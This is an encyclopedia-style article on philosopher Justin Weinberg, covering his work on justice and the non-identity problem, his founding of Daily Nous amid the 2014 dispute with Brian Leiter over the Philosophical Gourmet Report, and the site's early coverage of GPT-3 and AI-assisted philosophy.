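# Justin Weinberg, philosopher and founding editor of Daily Nous

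## Education, academic post and philosophical research

Justin Weinberg is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of South Carolina. He works on ethics, political philosophy and metaphilosophy, the study of the nature, aims and methods of philosophy. Philosophers know him best as the founder and editor of Daily Nous, a news and discussion site for their profession that he started in March 2014. By then he had tenure and had published several papers on justice and well-being.

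Weinberg took his first degree at the State University of New York at Binghamton. The philosophy department there worked largely in the Continental tradition of modern German and French philosophy, but two members who did not, Abisi Sharakiya and John Arthur, introduced him to moral and political philosophy in the English-speaking, analytic tradition. He wrote a senior thesis under Sharakiya on G. A. Cohen's criticisms of Robert Nozick. Nozick had defended libertarianism, the view that a just state does little more than protect people, their property and their contracts, and Cohen was among his most persistent critics on the left. Weinberg was a libertarian of a sort when he began. He has recalled that Cohen's arguments led him to give up much of that position, and that he found this liberating because he no longer had to check whether an argument threatened something he felt bound to defend.

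Weinberg then spent a year at Harvard in the later 1990s as a non-degree graduate student. He took classes with T. M. Scanlon, Hilary Putnam, Derek Parfit, Amartya Sen and Robert Nozick, and later disagreed with Parfit and Sen in his papers. After that year, he did his doctorate at Georgetown University under Henry Richardson.

Sources differ slightly on when Weinberg finished his doctorate. His University of South Carolina faculty page, *Justin Weinberg*, gives 2004. Georgetown University's *Placement Record* lists him among the doctorates of 2003–2004, while Richardson's curriculum vitae (2023), which lists his dissertation students, dates the defence to December 2004 and notes that the degree came with distinction. December is likelier, since Weinberg remembers entering the job market in the autumn of 2004, just before he defended. That first search led to a visiting post at the College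 of William and Mary in Virginia. A second search the following year brought two offers. He accepted South Carolina's, so he must have moved there in about 2006. Georgetown University's *PhD Placements* announced his tenure in May 2013.

### What a government may do beyond justice

In *Is Government Supererogation Possible?* (2011), Weinberg asked whether a government can do more good than it has to. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2002) defines supererogatory acts as those that go beyond the call of duty, meaning that they are morally good but not strictly required. The usual examples are individuals, such as the Good Samaritan or the saints and heroes in J. O. Urmson's 1958 article, which opened the modern, non-religious discussion.

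Governments appear to perform supererogatory acts, meaning good acts that go beyond what justice requires. They put on celebrations, restore historic buildings and give grants to poets. Many people think such a grant is good, even though a poet who gets none has suffered no injustice. Weinberg argues that most of these acts are wrong on the common view that only the requirements of justice entitle a government to coerce people. Roughly, his reasoning is that taxes fund the grant, and people pay taxes under threat of penalty. If the grant is supererogatory, justice does not require it, so on that view the government has coerced taxpayers without being entitled to.

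Weinberg expects many readers to dislike this conclusion, but part of his point is that avoiding it by rejecting the common view also causes problems. Anyone who thinks a government may tax people to support poetry has to say which other goods can justify coercion and which cannot. A defender of arts funding might reply instead that justice requires some support for public culture. That would justify the grant, but as a duty, so the government would still not have done anything supererogatory.

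### Whether justice has to be practical

The argument about grants assumes that we know what justice requires. Two years later, in *The Practicality of Political Philosophy*, Weinberg used a dispute over whether principles of justice must be practical to ask how anyone could know this. *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing*, an earlier draft on the same subject, presents a spectrum from a utopianism that describes ideal persons in highly favourable circumstances to a strict realism that recommends little beyond the society we already have.

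The published paper divides the debate more sharply into two camps. "Idealists", such as Cohen and David Estlund, hold that a principle of justice can be correct even if nobody ever manages to live by it. "Implementers", such as Sen and Colin Farrelly, think that a theory nobody can put into effect fails as a theory of justice. Much of their disagreement concerns idealization, which means setting aside evidence about people and institutions and asking which principles would suit an idealized society. In such a society, for instance, everyone complies with what justice asks, and the right institutions exist and work well. Farrelly's objection to John Rawls, the most influential theorist of this kind, illustrates the risk. Rawls ranks protecting basic liberties above promoting welfare, but protecting liberties costs money, and where it costs a great deal this ranking may leave people very badly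 off.

Weinberg argues that both camps are mistaken and share a faulty idea of what "practical" means, which he calls the implementation-prediction conception. On this conception, a principle is practical if there is a plausible and desirable route from the present to the society it describes, and if the predictions that help justify it are accurate enough. Implementers hold theories to this standard and idealists refuse to, but Weinberg thinks both claim to know more than they do.

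Weinberg argues against the idealists, who believe that we can know which principles are correct and that a correct principle need not be practical, so possibly nobody has ever lived under it or ever will. It follows that we can know a principle to be correct without any experience of it, which Weinberg denies. His example is wine, on which he had already published an essay in 2008, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Justin Weinberg*. Nobody can tell that a given wine is excellent without tasting it, and nobody could work out what makes wine excellent without tasting either. Drinkers had to find out that wine can be complex, or that its flavours can arrive in layers, before they could treat complexity as a merit and start looking for it. He thinks equality is similar. Being told that justice requires equality is not much help until one knows whether this means equality of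 income, welfare, opportunity or political voice, and how much of one to give up for another. People learn that in part by living with different equalities and finding out which of them matter. He acknowledges a debt here to Richardson's work on practical reasoning.

An obvious objection is that we know slavery is wrong and don't need to try it to find out. Weinberg answers that his claim is about how people came to know this, not about what makes slavery wrong. He suggests that our present certainty is due in large part to long experience of the damage. He also allows that people can learn from the experience of others and reason from practices they know to be wrong to relevantly similar ones. This seems right, but it is a large concession, because the more such reasoning can establish, the less a new principle of justice needs a trial of its own.

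Weinberg thinks the implementers are overconfident about the future. They want to rule out principles that nobody could carry out, but he points to many developments that earlier generations had no reason to think possible. He distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. We do not know what would happen under a new principle (descriptive ignorance), and even if we did, we would not know what we would come to think of it (evaluative ignorance). For example, someone who goes to the opera to please a relative may end up loving it. Public attitudes to women's suffrage and in vitro fertilisation also changed a great deal once people had lived with them.

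Weinberg instead proposes the experimentation-learning conception of practicality. In this sense, a principle is practical if people can try it out now or in the foreseeable future and could reasonably hope to learn from the trial whether they would endorse the principle after living with it. The role of ideal theory is then to supply candidate principles that owe little to the status quo. The role of nonideal theory, which starts from realistic assumptions, is to determine which candidates people can test and how. His model is American federalism as Justice Louis Brandeis described it in 1932, with a single state serving as a laboratory for social and economic experiments. Weinberg concedes that the present United States does not work like this and that the Constitution may leave too little room for it.

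Weinberg answers the worry that residents would be guinea pigs by saying that they could choose which experiment to live in, and that we learn something from an experiment everyone wants to leave. He answers the worry about harm by saying that if our own society is unjust, putting off the experiments harms people as well. That is true, but it does not show that they would suffer less from the experiments. The philosopher Chris Bertram objected that a trial only tests policies, never the principle behind them. Weinberg compares this to testing a hypothesis about how light interacts with metals, where one test is too few but nobody demands every combination of light and metal.

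He is more tentative about adaptive preferences, people's tendency to come to like what they are stuck with, and admits that this needs more work. It may be his hardest problem. If living under a principle changes how people judge it, they could later approve of it because of its merits or only because they are used to it, and the experimentation-learning standard alone is not enough to determine which.

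### Whether it matters who exists

Another of Weinberg's papers concerns the non-identity problem, which arises when a person's existence depends on the choice under discussion. In Parfit's example, a girl decides to have a child now, though a child she had later would get a better start in life. If she had waited, this child would never have existed, and someone else would have been born instead. So unless the child's life is worse than nothing, her decision was not worse for him, though it is natural to say that it was bad for him. The problem is to explain what, if anything, is wrong with such a choice when it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been.

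Weinberg's *Non-Identity Matters, Sometimes* (2013), published in *Utilitas*, argues that it sometimes matters morally whether an act has bad effects on people who would have existed anyway or on people who exist only because of the act. On Parfit's No-Difference View, neither act is worse if the effects are equally bad. Weinberg's main example is deafness, based loosely on a newspaper story about parents who chose to conceive a deaf child. He compares a deaf child who would otherwise have existed with hearing to a deaf child who would otherwise not have existed. He assumes that deafness makes a person somewhat badly off, but grants that this is controversial and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition.

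Weinberg expects counterexamples in which the difference seems not to matter, and he uses psychology to weaken them. He cites, among other work, Paul Slovic's research on "psychic numbing", the failure of people's concern to keep pace with a growing number of victims. So when a case involves large numbers, a reader's failure to feel a difference between two outcomes is poor evidence that there is none.

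Parfit also had a newer argument, which relies on a case with three possible outcomes. The case uses length of life to represent how good a life is.

| Outcome | Who lives, and to what age | Plain total | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adam 70, Bernard 40 | 110 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| B | Bernard 90, Charles 10 | 100 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| C | Charles 50, David 20 | 70 | 10 − 50 = −40 |

This is awkward for anyone who rejects the No-Difference View. Bernard loses 50 years if A comes about instead of B, and Charles loses 40 if B comes about instead of C. Suppose we count such losses twice because they fall on people who would exist either way. A then scores 60 against B's 100, and B scores 60 against C's 70. We would then prefer B to A and C to B, although the total gets worse at each step.

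Weinberg's solution is the Adjusted Value View, which he had developed with Molly Gardner in *How Lives Measure Up* (2013). It takes the best-off relevant person as the ideal, here Bernard at 90, and subtracts from every other life its shortfall from that ideal. Adam's 70 falls 20 short, so it counts as 50. The adjusted totals in the table change the value of each outcome but still rank A above B and B above C, as Parfit's view does. Weinberg takes this to show that non-identity can make a difference without changing the ranking. The example supports him less than it seems to, because with two people in each outcome and one fixed ideal, the adjusted total is always twice the plain total minus 180, so the ranking could not have changed, whoever the people were.

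Like Weinberg, Michael Otsuka has argued against Parfit that it makes a moral difference whether a person is worse off than she could have been. Ordinary intuition may favour Parfit, though. In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota tested non-experts with short written cases and versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another who has no say. The participants' choices fitted the No-Difference View. This counts against treating Weinberg's judgement about the deafness case as common sense, but it does not refute him, since he claims only that the difference matters sometimes.

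### Political outlook and current work

Around 2015 Weinberg described his own politics, partly in reply to critics who had portrayed him as a radical left-wing feminist. He accepted "feminist" but doubted "radical" and "left-wing". He called himself a Millian, after John Stuart Mill, because he hoped that individual liberty and the greatest overall welfare could go together, and so preferred policies that enable people over those that restrict them. He shared the economist Friedrich Hayek's respect for local, specialised knowledge that is hard to systematize. Like John Rawls, he rejected desert as a basis for justice and thought that morally arbitrary factors should not determine people's prospects in life. But he saw no intrinsic value in material equality, and thought he was probably much fonder of markets than the typical philosophy professor. He also had a Brandeisian wariness of large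 institutions and concentrated power.

He added that he is a pluralist about "the agency of justice", meaning that he sees government as one agent of justice alongside individuals, civic groups, charities and even businesses. He had already argued in *Norms and the Agency of Justice* (2009; abstract on PhilPeople) that political philosophers neglect social norms in favour of principles, rights, laws and policies. His pluralism softens his argument about poetry grants, since a private foundation can pay the poet without taxing anyone.

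Weinberg regards philosophy as a search for truth rather than a kind of therapy, and thinks it could in principle finish answering its questions, perhaps with help from artificial intelligence. But he considered it silly to suppose that analytic philosophers, himself included, had discovered the right questions and the right method within the last century.

At that time he was planning two books, one on idealization in political philosophy and one on value pluralism (the idea that there are several basic kinds of good) and what it means for everyday matters such as love and regret. His University of South Carolina page lists his current research as the personal and social value of disagreement. The selected publications on that page stop in 2014, and his interest in disagreement shows mainly in his teaching and talks. He regularly teaches Philosophy of Disagreement and occasionally writes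 on his personal blog, Disagree. The subject fits his view that nobody yet knows which principles of justice are correct. He also teaches metaphilosophy, contemporary political philosophy and an introductory course, Philosophy and the Future, which he first taught in an earlier version as a graduate student at Georgetown.

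## The founding of Daily Nous and how it works

In early 2014 Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher and Nietzsche scholar at the University of Chicago, ran both the main news blog for academic philosophers and the best-known ranking of their graduate programmes. The ranking began in 1989, when Leiter was a graduate student at Michigan and wrote five or six pages for undergraduates there on the best doctoral programmes, as he recalled in an interview (What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?, *Brian Leiter*, 2015). Other students photocopied the pages for their friends, copies circulated for years, and New York University put the list online in 1996. It became the Philosophical Gourmet Report (PGR), a pun on the Gourman Report, an older general ranking that Leiter thought worthless. The PGR's editors measure reputation by asking selected philosophers to rate the faculty of each department, overall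 and by field. Leiter started the blog, Leiter Reports, in August 2003, partly so that he could use it to update the ranking.

The PGR met a need. Weinberg had applied to graduate school in the 1990s with little to go on beyond posters and the names of philosophers he had read, and he has agreed that such a ranking would have helped a typical undergraduate of the time. But it also gave its editor a good deal of influence. S-USIH's *The Rise and Fall of the Philosophical Gourmet Report* (2014), a post on a blog for intellectual historians, described the PGR as one of the most powerful institutions in American philosophy and noted a common complaint that it was biased against Continental philosophy. Leiter has answered that the PGR only shows students a hierarchy that already exists, and that the hierarchy roughly follows clarity and rigour, though by 2015 he had some doubts about the second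 point.

### Why Weinberg started a rival

Weinberg launched Daily Nous on 7 March 2014. The name plays on "news" and the Greek word for intellect. In an interview with What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher? a little over a year later, he explained why he started it. His main concern was that one person, Leiter, controlled both the profession's primary news source and its ranking, a concentration of power he thought should worry anyone, whoever held it. He also objected to the hostile rhetoric on Leiter's blog, which he thought frightened people, especially junior ones, and encouraged philosophers' tendency to be combative. And he suspected that Leiter's influence was spreading too narrow a view of what good philosophy is.

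Weinberg gave several reasons for starting the site himself. Earlier alternatives had failed to catch on. He thought he could do the job reasonably well, he knew many people in the profession, and he was willing to put his name to the site so that readers could hold him accountable. He also had tenure, so he could withstand criticism. He added that he was having a bad week and wanted a distraction. When Leiter asked him soon after the launch why he should be the one to do it, Weinberg compared himself to a man who opens a taco cart outside a restaurant that has just failed a health inspection.

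Weinberg takes the site's success as evidence that many philosophers had wanted a change. It is some evidence, but a public quarrel six months after Daily Nous began gave philosophers another reason to look for a new source of news.

### The September Statement

The quarrel began over job placement figures. Carolyn Dicey Jennings, of the University of California, Merced, was developing a way to compare doctoral programmes by their graduates' success on the job market, so that applicants could consider something besides reputation. On his blog on 1 July 2014, Leiter attacked her figures as misleading, casting doubt on her ability and judgement. Carrie Ichikawa Jenkins, of the University of British Columbia, then posted a pledge to treat other philosophers with respect. Leiter sent her a derisive e-mail, in which he also said that calling him unprofessional was probably defamatory in Canada.

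The pledge said that Jenkins would not treat people who regularly fell short of its standards as normal or representative members of the profession. It did not name Leiter, but he thought she meant him. In Leiter (2014), *Cyber-smear campaigns and the future of the PGR*, he said that he regretted sending an intemperate e-mail but that the context explained why he had.

On 23 September, Sally Haslanger and David Velleman published parts of this e-mail, and of others Leiter had sent to Noelle McAfee of Emory University. According to Leiter's *2014 in review (September)* (2014), the boycott statement, which became known as the September Statement, came out on 24 September. Its signatories declined to do further voluntary work for the PGR while Leiter controlled it. In *The Revolt Against Leiter* (2014), on Balkinization, the law professor Brian Tamanaha reported 600 signatures within days and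 quoted the signatories' worry about the example that tolerating such behaviour would set for graduate students.

The threat to the ranking may have been smaller than the 600 signatures suggest. About 550 people had been nominated as evaluators for the 2014 edition, and in *Philosophical Gourmet, PGR, Boycott, Carrie Jenkins*, Leiter (2017) counted about 55 of them among the signatories. Roughly nine in ten signatories were therefore refusing work they had not been asked to do.

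Simon Cabulea May, a political philosopher at Florida State University, took up this objection in *The September Statement*, a guest post on Daily Nous. He argued that the refusal to take part was never meant to make the survey unworkable. In his view, keeping Leiter as editor of the profession's semi-official ranking signalled to everyone that the profession found his conduct acceptable, and a mass refusal would show vulnerable philosophers that it did not. May said that he respected Leiter and valued the PGR, especially for foreign students, who have no other way of knowing which departments are strong. Leiter replied that people who take part in the survey endorse his work on it, but not his e-mails or his atheism. He doubted that his editorship silenced anyone, since the internet was full of criticism of him. May's argument seems better if the editorship is an honour that the profession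 confers, and Leiter's if it is a job that he did well.

Leiter also asked his readers whether he should produce the next edition. About 56% of the roughly 3,000 votes were against, which he attributed to a social media campaign. More serious pressure came from the PGR's own advisory board, where a majority of members asked him to hand over the ranking in a letter drafted by David Chalmers, Jonathan Schaffer, Susanna Siegel and Jason Stanley. Daily Nous' *Leiter Responds* reported that he rejected the options that required him to leave immediately, because he had already done much of the work on the 2014 edition.

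In October they agreed that Leiter would edit that edition jointly with Berit Brogaard of the University of Miami, then hand the editorship to her and join the advisory board. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Controversial Philosopher Will Step Down as Editor of Influential Rankings* reported that the board had voted overwhelmingly for the change. Leiter later said that he had refused to step down from the 2014 edition and had not wanted to produce another one anyway. He also disputed the Statement's account of the facts, and he reported in *The boycott statement from September contained falsehoods* (2014) that his lawyer had written to Jenkins and her colleague Jonathan Ichikawa about it in December.

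The arrangement did not satisfy everyone. The University of Nottingham's Department of Philosophy, in its *Departmental statement regarding the Philosophical Gourmet Report*, asked the PGR not to evaluate it while Leiter had any role, even an advisory one. A year later, Daily Nous' *Leadership of the Philosophical Gourmet Report* (2015) addressed readers' questions about who was really in charge, since Leiter's blog still carried news of the PGR. Weinberg raised the point again in *A Suggestion Regarding PGR Updates*, when Brogaard and Christopher Pynes were preparing the first edition without Leiter as an editor. The ranking had therefore continued after the intellectual historians' blog announced its "fall" in 2014.

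Weinberg reported all this as it happened and also took a side. In Daily Nous' *Leiter to Step Down from PGR / The New Consensus* (2014), he wrote that philosophers were coming to agree that they should no longer tolerate abuses of power, and that criticism, unlike insults, is a form of respect. He also thanked Leiter for his work on the ranking and the blog. One commenter asked Weinberg to stick to the news. Others pointed out that Weinberg might gain advertising money from Leiter's decline, and one suggested that he publish the site's accounts every year. Leiter later denied that such a consensus existed, arguing that polemic is a staple of philosophy.

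The commenters had a point about the conflict of interest, since Daily Nous's account of 2014 is a competitor's, though much of it consists of documents and quotations that readers can check. Weinberg himself complained that the Statement dwelt on one e-mail when he saw a pattern going back years. He still defended Leiter against the charge of opposing efforts to diversify philosophy. He thought Leiter held a common view of philosophical quality and did not want to give it up for the sake of inclusiveness.

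### How the site works

Weinberg produces Daily Nous largely by himself and relies on readers for much of its material. A month after the launch, he posted a note on the site thanking those who had sent in news and asking for more. News items are still the core of the site. They cover appointments, deaths, threats to departments, misconduct cases and disputes among philosophers, and readers can usually discuss them in the comments. In an editor's note in the site's *Site Issues*, Weinberg explained that he does not post every story he considers newsworthy, because there can be other reasons not to.

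Daily Nous runs several regular features alongside the news. In the "Philosophers On" series, several philosophers each write a short comment on a current issue, such as a puzzling physics experiment in 2019 or the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The Heap of Links collects links to philosophical reading elsewhere, and posts called "Mini-Heap" gather the recent additions. A weekly update lists new material in online philosophy resources, and Weinberg later added book reviews from academic journals to it. He posts less when he is travelling and in the summer, and during one conference he filled the week with guest posts.

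The site shows Weinberg's name in the byline of guest posts and gives the real author in the title or in his introduction. For example, the title of Lebron (2015), *A Response to Brian Leiter from the Margins*, identifies it as a guest post by Christopher Lebron, then at Yale. The case against Leiter in that post is Lebron's, and the argument for signing the September Statement is May's, even if Weinberg agreed with much of both. Weinberg is responsible for choosing to publish a guest post, but the post is not evidence of his own views.

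Advertising and reader support help pay for the site. It has advertising slots, and Weinberg has published appeals titled "Support Daily Nous". He has written that "thousands of philosophers" visit regularly, which is only a rough indication of the readership.

Weinberg moderates the comments, and says he aims for what he judges to be a good discussion. Daily Nous strongly prefers real names but allows pseudonyms if the commenter gives a working e-mail address and keeps to one name. It does not accept names such as "anon", and anyone caught posing as several people faces a ban. The rules seem to have tightened. In October 2014, when "anon" was a common name on the site, Weinberg only asked people to use anonymity sparingly. One reader objected, in Daily Nous (2014), that pseudonyms let philosophers disagree online and still meet at a conference without bad feeling, and that a sensible moderator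 could deal with the rudeness. The present policy keeps that advantage for people who stick to one pseudonym. In *A Few Reminders about Commenting Here*, which he wrote after blocking a commenter, Weinberg allowed people to change names when the topic called for it. He has since added a passage on using AI to write comments, as Daily Nous announced.

### Criticisms of Weinberg as editor

By Weinberg's account, Leiter's first complaint, made privately in the early days of Daily Nous, was that Weinberg was taking material from Leiter Reports. Leiter hinted at legal action for "misappropriation of 'hot news'", an American legal doctrine that sometimes protects a publisher from a competitor who takes its time-sensitive reporting. Weinberg says that Leiter had the facts wrong and that the lawyers he consulted very much doubted the doctrine could apply to such a dispute. Nothing suggests that Leiter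 sued.

Leiter's longest-running complaint is that Daily Nous encourages philosophers to be too easily offended. In his 2015 interview he described this tendency as the illiberal view that people should suppress speech when it hurts or offends certain groups. In his post *Uncomplicated*, Leiter called Weinberg a consistent opponent of academic freedom and cited three cases. Laura Kipnis of Northwestern University faced complaints from students after writing about sexual politics on campus, and Marquette University suspended John McAdams after he criticised a graduate instructor on his blog. The third case concerned John Finnis, a legal philosopher at Oxford, whose writings on homosexuality had led students to petition against his teaching. Weinberg had called the Finnis case morally and practically complicated, but Leiter thought it was not complicated at all. Leiter admitted in the same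 post that Weinberg had been on the right side in the dispute over Rebecca Tuvel's article on changing race, so "consistent" is too strong. He also admitted he found the site useful.

Weinberg gave his fullest reply in 2015, before the Finnis case. He denied that complaining shows a lack of toughness. A diner who sends back an overcooked steak has to break a social norm, he argued, and nobody tells him to toughen up. Weinberg also distinguished being sensitive, which means feeling the same thing more strongly than others do, from being perceptive, which means noticing problems that others miss. He thought that telling perceptive people to toughen up is beside the point, and that telling sensitive people to do so amounts to asking them to change their personalities so that others don't have to change their behaviour. He granted that some people demand more accommodation than is reasonable.

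This is a good answer to the charge that complainers are weak, but it does not settle the question about academic freedom. Someone can think that philosophers should be kinder to each other and still deny that a university should discipline anyone for being unkind. To answer Leiter on academic freedom, Weinberg would have to say when a complaint justifies a penalty, which he does not do in this part of his reply.

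Some readers have accused him of moderating too heavily. Weinberg answered that he rejects very few comments and that the site's spam filter had removed some before he saw them, which the philosopher Jon Cogburn discovered. Leiter published a different complaint from Daniel Kaufman of Missouri State University. Kaufman had considered Weinberg ideological but an honest broker. He changed his mind after Weinberg wrote a post in January 2018 taking apart an interview Kaufman had given, and later that year told him in a comment thread to stop pretending to know subfields he dismissed. Kaufman wrote to Weinberg that this was unfair and stopped commenting, and he says he got no answer. The episode fits poorly with Weinberg's 2015 claim that he did not use Daily Nous to humiliate people.

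Kaufman's complaint, like many of the others, was partly about politics. When critics called Weinberg a radical left-wing ideologue, he replied by setting out his actual views, including a fondness for markets. That addresses the label, but a liberal editor can still choose stories and guest authors in a slanted way, and finding out whether Weinberg does would require a count of what he publishes. Leiter has continued to raise the issue. After the philosopher John Searle died in 2025, Leiter cited the discussion on Daily Nous as evidence that philosophy blogs had split into political camps.

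In August 2014 Weinberg published a post about philosophical topics that would especially appeal to women. Many readers objected, and he later called the post ill-considered and said he thought he deserved much of the criticism. He welcomed readers' suggestions when he redesigned the site that October.

### Ten years on

On 7 March 2024, Weinberg marked the site's tenth anniversary in Daily Nous (2024) by thanking readers for their trust and criticisms. Most replies were congratulations. One reader thanked him for helping to publicise a yearly malaria fundraiser that had begun as a graduate student's project, and another asked what it would take to keep the site going for ten more years.

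Journalists and scholars have used Daily Nous as a source on the philosophy profession. The *New York Times* cited it in its 2017 obituary of Derek Parfit and in 2023 called it a "popular philosophy news website". The *Financial Times* cited it in a 2020 column on artificial intelligence. Academic papers on ideological hostility among philosophers and on the ethics of public shaming also cite it. In 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center directed readers of *Exploring the Future of Philosophy* to a guest post on the site. In that post, Peter Suber, David Weinberger and others asked whether philosophy needs its own institute outside the universities now that departments are shrinking.

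## The first coverage of AI, 2020 to 2023

Weinberg considered what AI might do for philosophy before Daily Nous had much to report on it. In his 2015 interview, he suggested that philosophy could one day finish its work if there is a finite number of distinct basic questions, philosophers make progress in answering them, perhaps with the help of AI, and humanity lasts long enough. He accepted all of these conditions except, perhaps, the last. People can go on improving an answer forever, but Weinberg thought that philosophers might make enough progress to answer their questions satisfactorily, though he admitted that this would be very strange. He mentioned AI only in passing and did not explain which part of the work it would do. Daily Nous took up the subject in a post titled "Will Computers Do Philosophy?", published some time before March 2021.

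### Nine philosophers on GPT-3

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce text and answer questions. On 30 July 2020, Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues), which discussed an LLM that OpenAI had recently released. Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher then at the University of York, guest-edited this instalment of the "Philosophers On" series. Weinberg (2026) called it the first Daily Nous post about LLMs in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, came out in 2019. A blogger used it to continue a mock Socratic dialogue that Weinberg had written, but *Automatic Gadfly*, which describes the experiment, appeared on another site.

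GPT-3 was mainly a much larger GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The contributors were interested in how it handled new tasks. Earlier systems usually needed fine-tuning, or extra training for each task, but GPT-3 could often manage with an instruction and a few examples. Amanda Askell, a philosopher then working at OpenAI, compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and GPT-3 to a student who wanders into a series of exams and does fairly well after looking at some sample questions. Askell acknowledged that GPT-3 was far below human level on most tasks and had difficulty determining whether a passage implied or contradicted a given statement.

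The nine contributors wrote short comments under three headings: consciousness and intelligence; power, justice and language; and creativity, humanity and understanding. David Chalmers of New York University thought that GPT-3 showed hints of general intelligence. One of his examples was its performance on letter puzzles, such as working out what iijjkk becomes if abc becomes abd. Melanie Mitchell, a fellow graduate student of his, had spent years writing a program that solved such puzzles. She found that GPT-3 did a reasonable job on them without special training, giving answers such as iijjll, though her own program was better. Chalmers was fascinated that a mindless process, analysing the statistics of language, could produce such abilities, but he still thought that human-level AI was probably decades away. He was inclined to grant GPT-3 a weak form of intelligence, at least by the standard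 of behaviour, and was open to the idea that it was conscious. He doubted that it was an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He left open whether a system that never connects its words to perception and action can understand them.

Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh was sure that GPT-3 did not understand. She argued that no single performance can amount to understanding, because understanding is the lifelong work of building and repairing the connections that hold a person's world together. GPT-3 had no history in which to do that work. She pointed to its essay on whether AI can be conscious, which reversed its position every few sentences. She predicted that a more powerful version would fail in the same ways.

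That prediction was wrong about essays, since later models can keep to one position through a long text. This doesn't refute Vallor's main argument, which is about what understanding is, not how good the output looks. But she also held that intelligence fails without this labour, and used GPT-3's failures as examples. Someone who still accepts her account has to find other failures or explain how a system can do so well without understanding.

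Zimmermann's own comment applies whether or not GPT-3 understood anything. The model had learned from what people write, so it reproduced their prejudices. OpenAI reported in its paper on GPT-3 that the words the model favoured in describing men included "lazy" and "fantastic", while those for women included "bubbly" and "naughty". Zimmermann argued that technical fixes would not be enough, because designers also have to decide what their categories mean. Anyone who builds a system to predict reoffending, for instance, has to decide what counts as "high risk", and social practices influence who gets that label. She concluded that even a perfect model would produce unjust results in an unjust world. This may be true, but a model could still produce less injustice than the officials it replaces, and someone deciding whether to use it would want to know that. Zimmermann would reply that present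 human practice is a poor baseline, and that we should first ask what the tool is for and how it shifts power.

Other contributors considered how people would use such models. Justin Khoo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for regulating political bots on free speech grounds, because large numbers of them can drown out sincere speakers. C. Thi Nguyen of the University of Utah worried that companies would train art-making systems on whatever they could count, such as clicks, and so miss most of what makes art valuable.

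In the comments, one reader objected that several contributors had made GPT-3 sound like brute statistics. The reader explained that, to predict the next word, GPT-3 builds dozens of internal representations of every word in its input and of how that word relates to the rest of the text. Other readers had GPT-3 write replies to the post. Chalmers used it to answer a reader's questions about consciousness, though he needed two or three attempts to get answers he could endorse. People usually posted the best of several outputs, which made the model look better than it was. Princeton University's centre for technology policy (CITP) soon brought the symposium to its own readers in *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*.

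### "Hey Sophi"

The GPT-3 post was mostly about the model and its possible effects on society. On 24 March 2021, Weinberg turned to what such technology might do for philosophers in the Daily Nous post *"Hey Sophi", or How Much Philosophy Will Computers Do?*. Part of his inspiration was Chris Reed's *Nature* article about Project Debater, an IBM system that had debated skilled humans in 2018 and 2019. It gave a four-minute speech and then rebutted its opponent's reply. Audiences thought it performed decently on almost two thirds of the topics. Weinberg tells his students that philosophy is not debate, since debaters want to win and philosophers want to understand. But some of the work is similar, and he thought computers might soon be able to set out the assumptions and implications of arguments in ordinary language, with only some human help.

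Weinberg pictured the knowledge that philosophy produces as a map, or a set of maps. The points on the map are questions, premises, assumptions, principles and theories, and the roads between them are arguments and inferences. A typical philosophical work maps a small area and gives other people directions through it. He thought computers could do much of the mapping and give directions too, once they were better at language and the structure of argument, or could simulate an understanding of language well enough.

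Weinberg illustrated the idea with an imaginary conversation between himself and a program called Sophi. He asks how a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, could argue for eternalism, the view that past, present and future times are equally real. Sophi finds a number of routes. Weinberg rules out those that rely on the supernatural or on moral facts outside the natural world, and his logic settings block some others. He chooses not to narrow down the more than 100 variants of consequentialism that Sophi is using. Sophi then displays ten routes, ranked by the average support for their premises among philosophers. Weinberg asks Sophi to rank the routes again by how well they fit his own philosophical and empirical assumptions, and to add notes on the objections to five of them.

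Those rankings matter because any two claims can be connected by adding the premise that if the first is true, so is the second. A useful map therefore has to separate good premises from bad ones, and average support is a poor way to do this. Suppose one argument has five premises, each of which 80% of philosophers accept, and another has two, each of which 70% accept. The longer argument has the higher average. But if we treat these percentages as independent probabilities, the probability that all its premises are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, compared with 0.7², or 0.49, for the shorter argument. Ranking by the user's own assumptions avoids this problem but favours arguments that the user was already likely to accept.

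Weinberg did not expect the technology to be flawless or to do everything people want from philosophy. He thought the most likely obstacle was philosophers themselves. Reed had noted that researchers still understood the structure of argument poorly, so developers might need philosophers to make the varieties of argument intelligible to a machine. Philosophers might not want to do that work, and departments might not count it as philosophy. There might also be little demand for more "efficient" philosophy. Such a tool needs users in order to become good, but people won't use it until it is. Weinberg thought it would be a pity if the project failed for such reasons, given what computing had done for mathematics. He suggested that philosophers find out about existing computational projects and that some graduate students learn to program.

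He seems to have overestimated how much the technology needed philosophers' cooperation. LLMs learned from ordinary text to summarise and criticise philosophical arguments, without philosophers first putting those arguments into a special form. His worry applies better to a map that people could rely on, because somebody would have to check its accuracy.

Kenny Easwaran, one of four people who replied, was less worried about demand. He compared Sophi to proof assistants, the programs that mathematicians use to check proofs step by step. These were still niche tools, but people working on certain problems, such as the four colour theorem, had found them very helpful. A few enthusiasts can use and improve a tool like Sophi, whereas a social network is useless until many people join it. Landon Elkind said he was using a proof assistant to redo *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's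 attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and had already formalized the 206 theorems in its sections on propositional logic. His project supports Easwaran's point about niches, though formal logic is the part of philosophy that least needs translating for a computer.

David Bourget, who works on the PhilPapers Surveys of philosophers' opinions, wrote that Weinberg's mapping tool was pretty much what he hoped the surveys would eventually become, though they were still very far from it, partly because of pandemic delays. The surveys could supply the figures Sophi uses for professional philosophers' support for each view, but finding the inferences between the views is a separate task.

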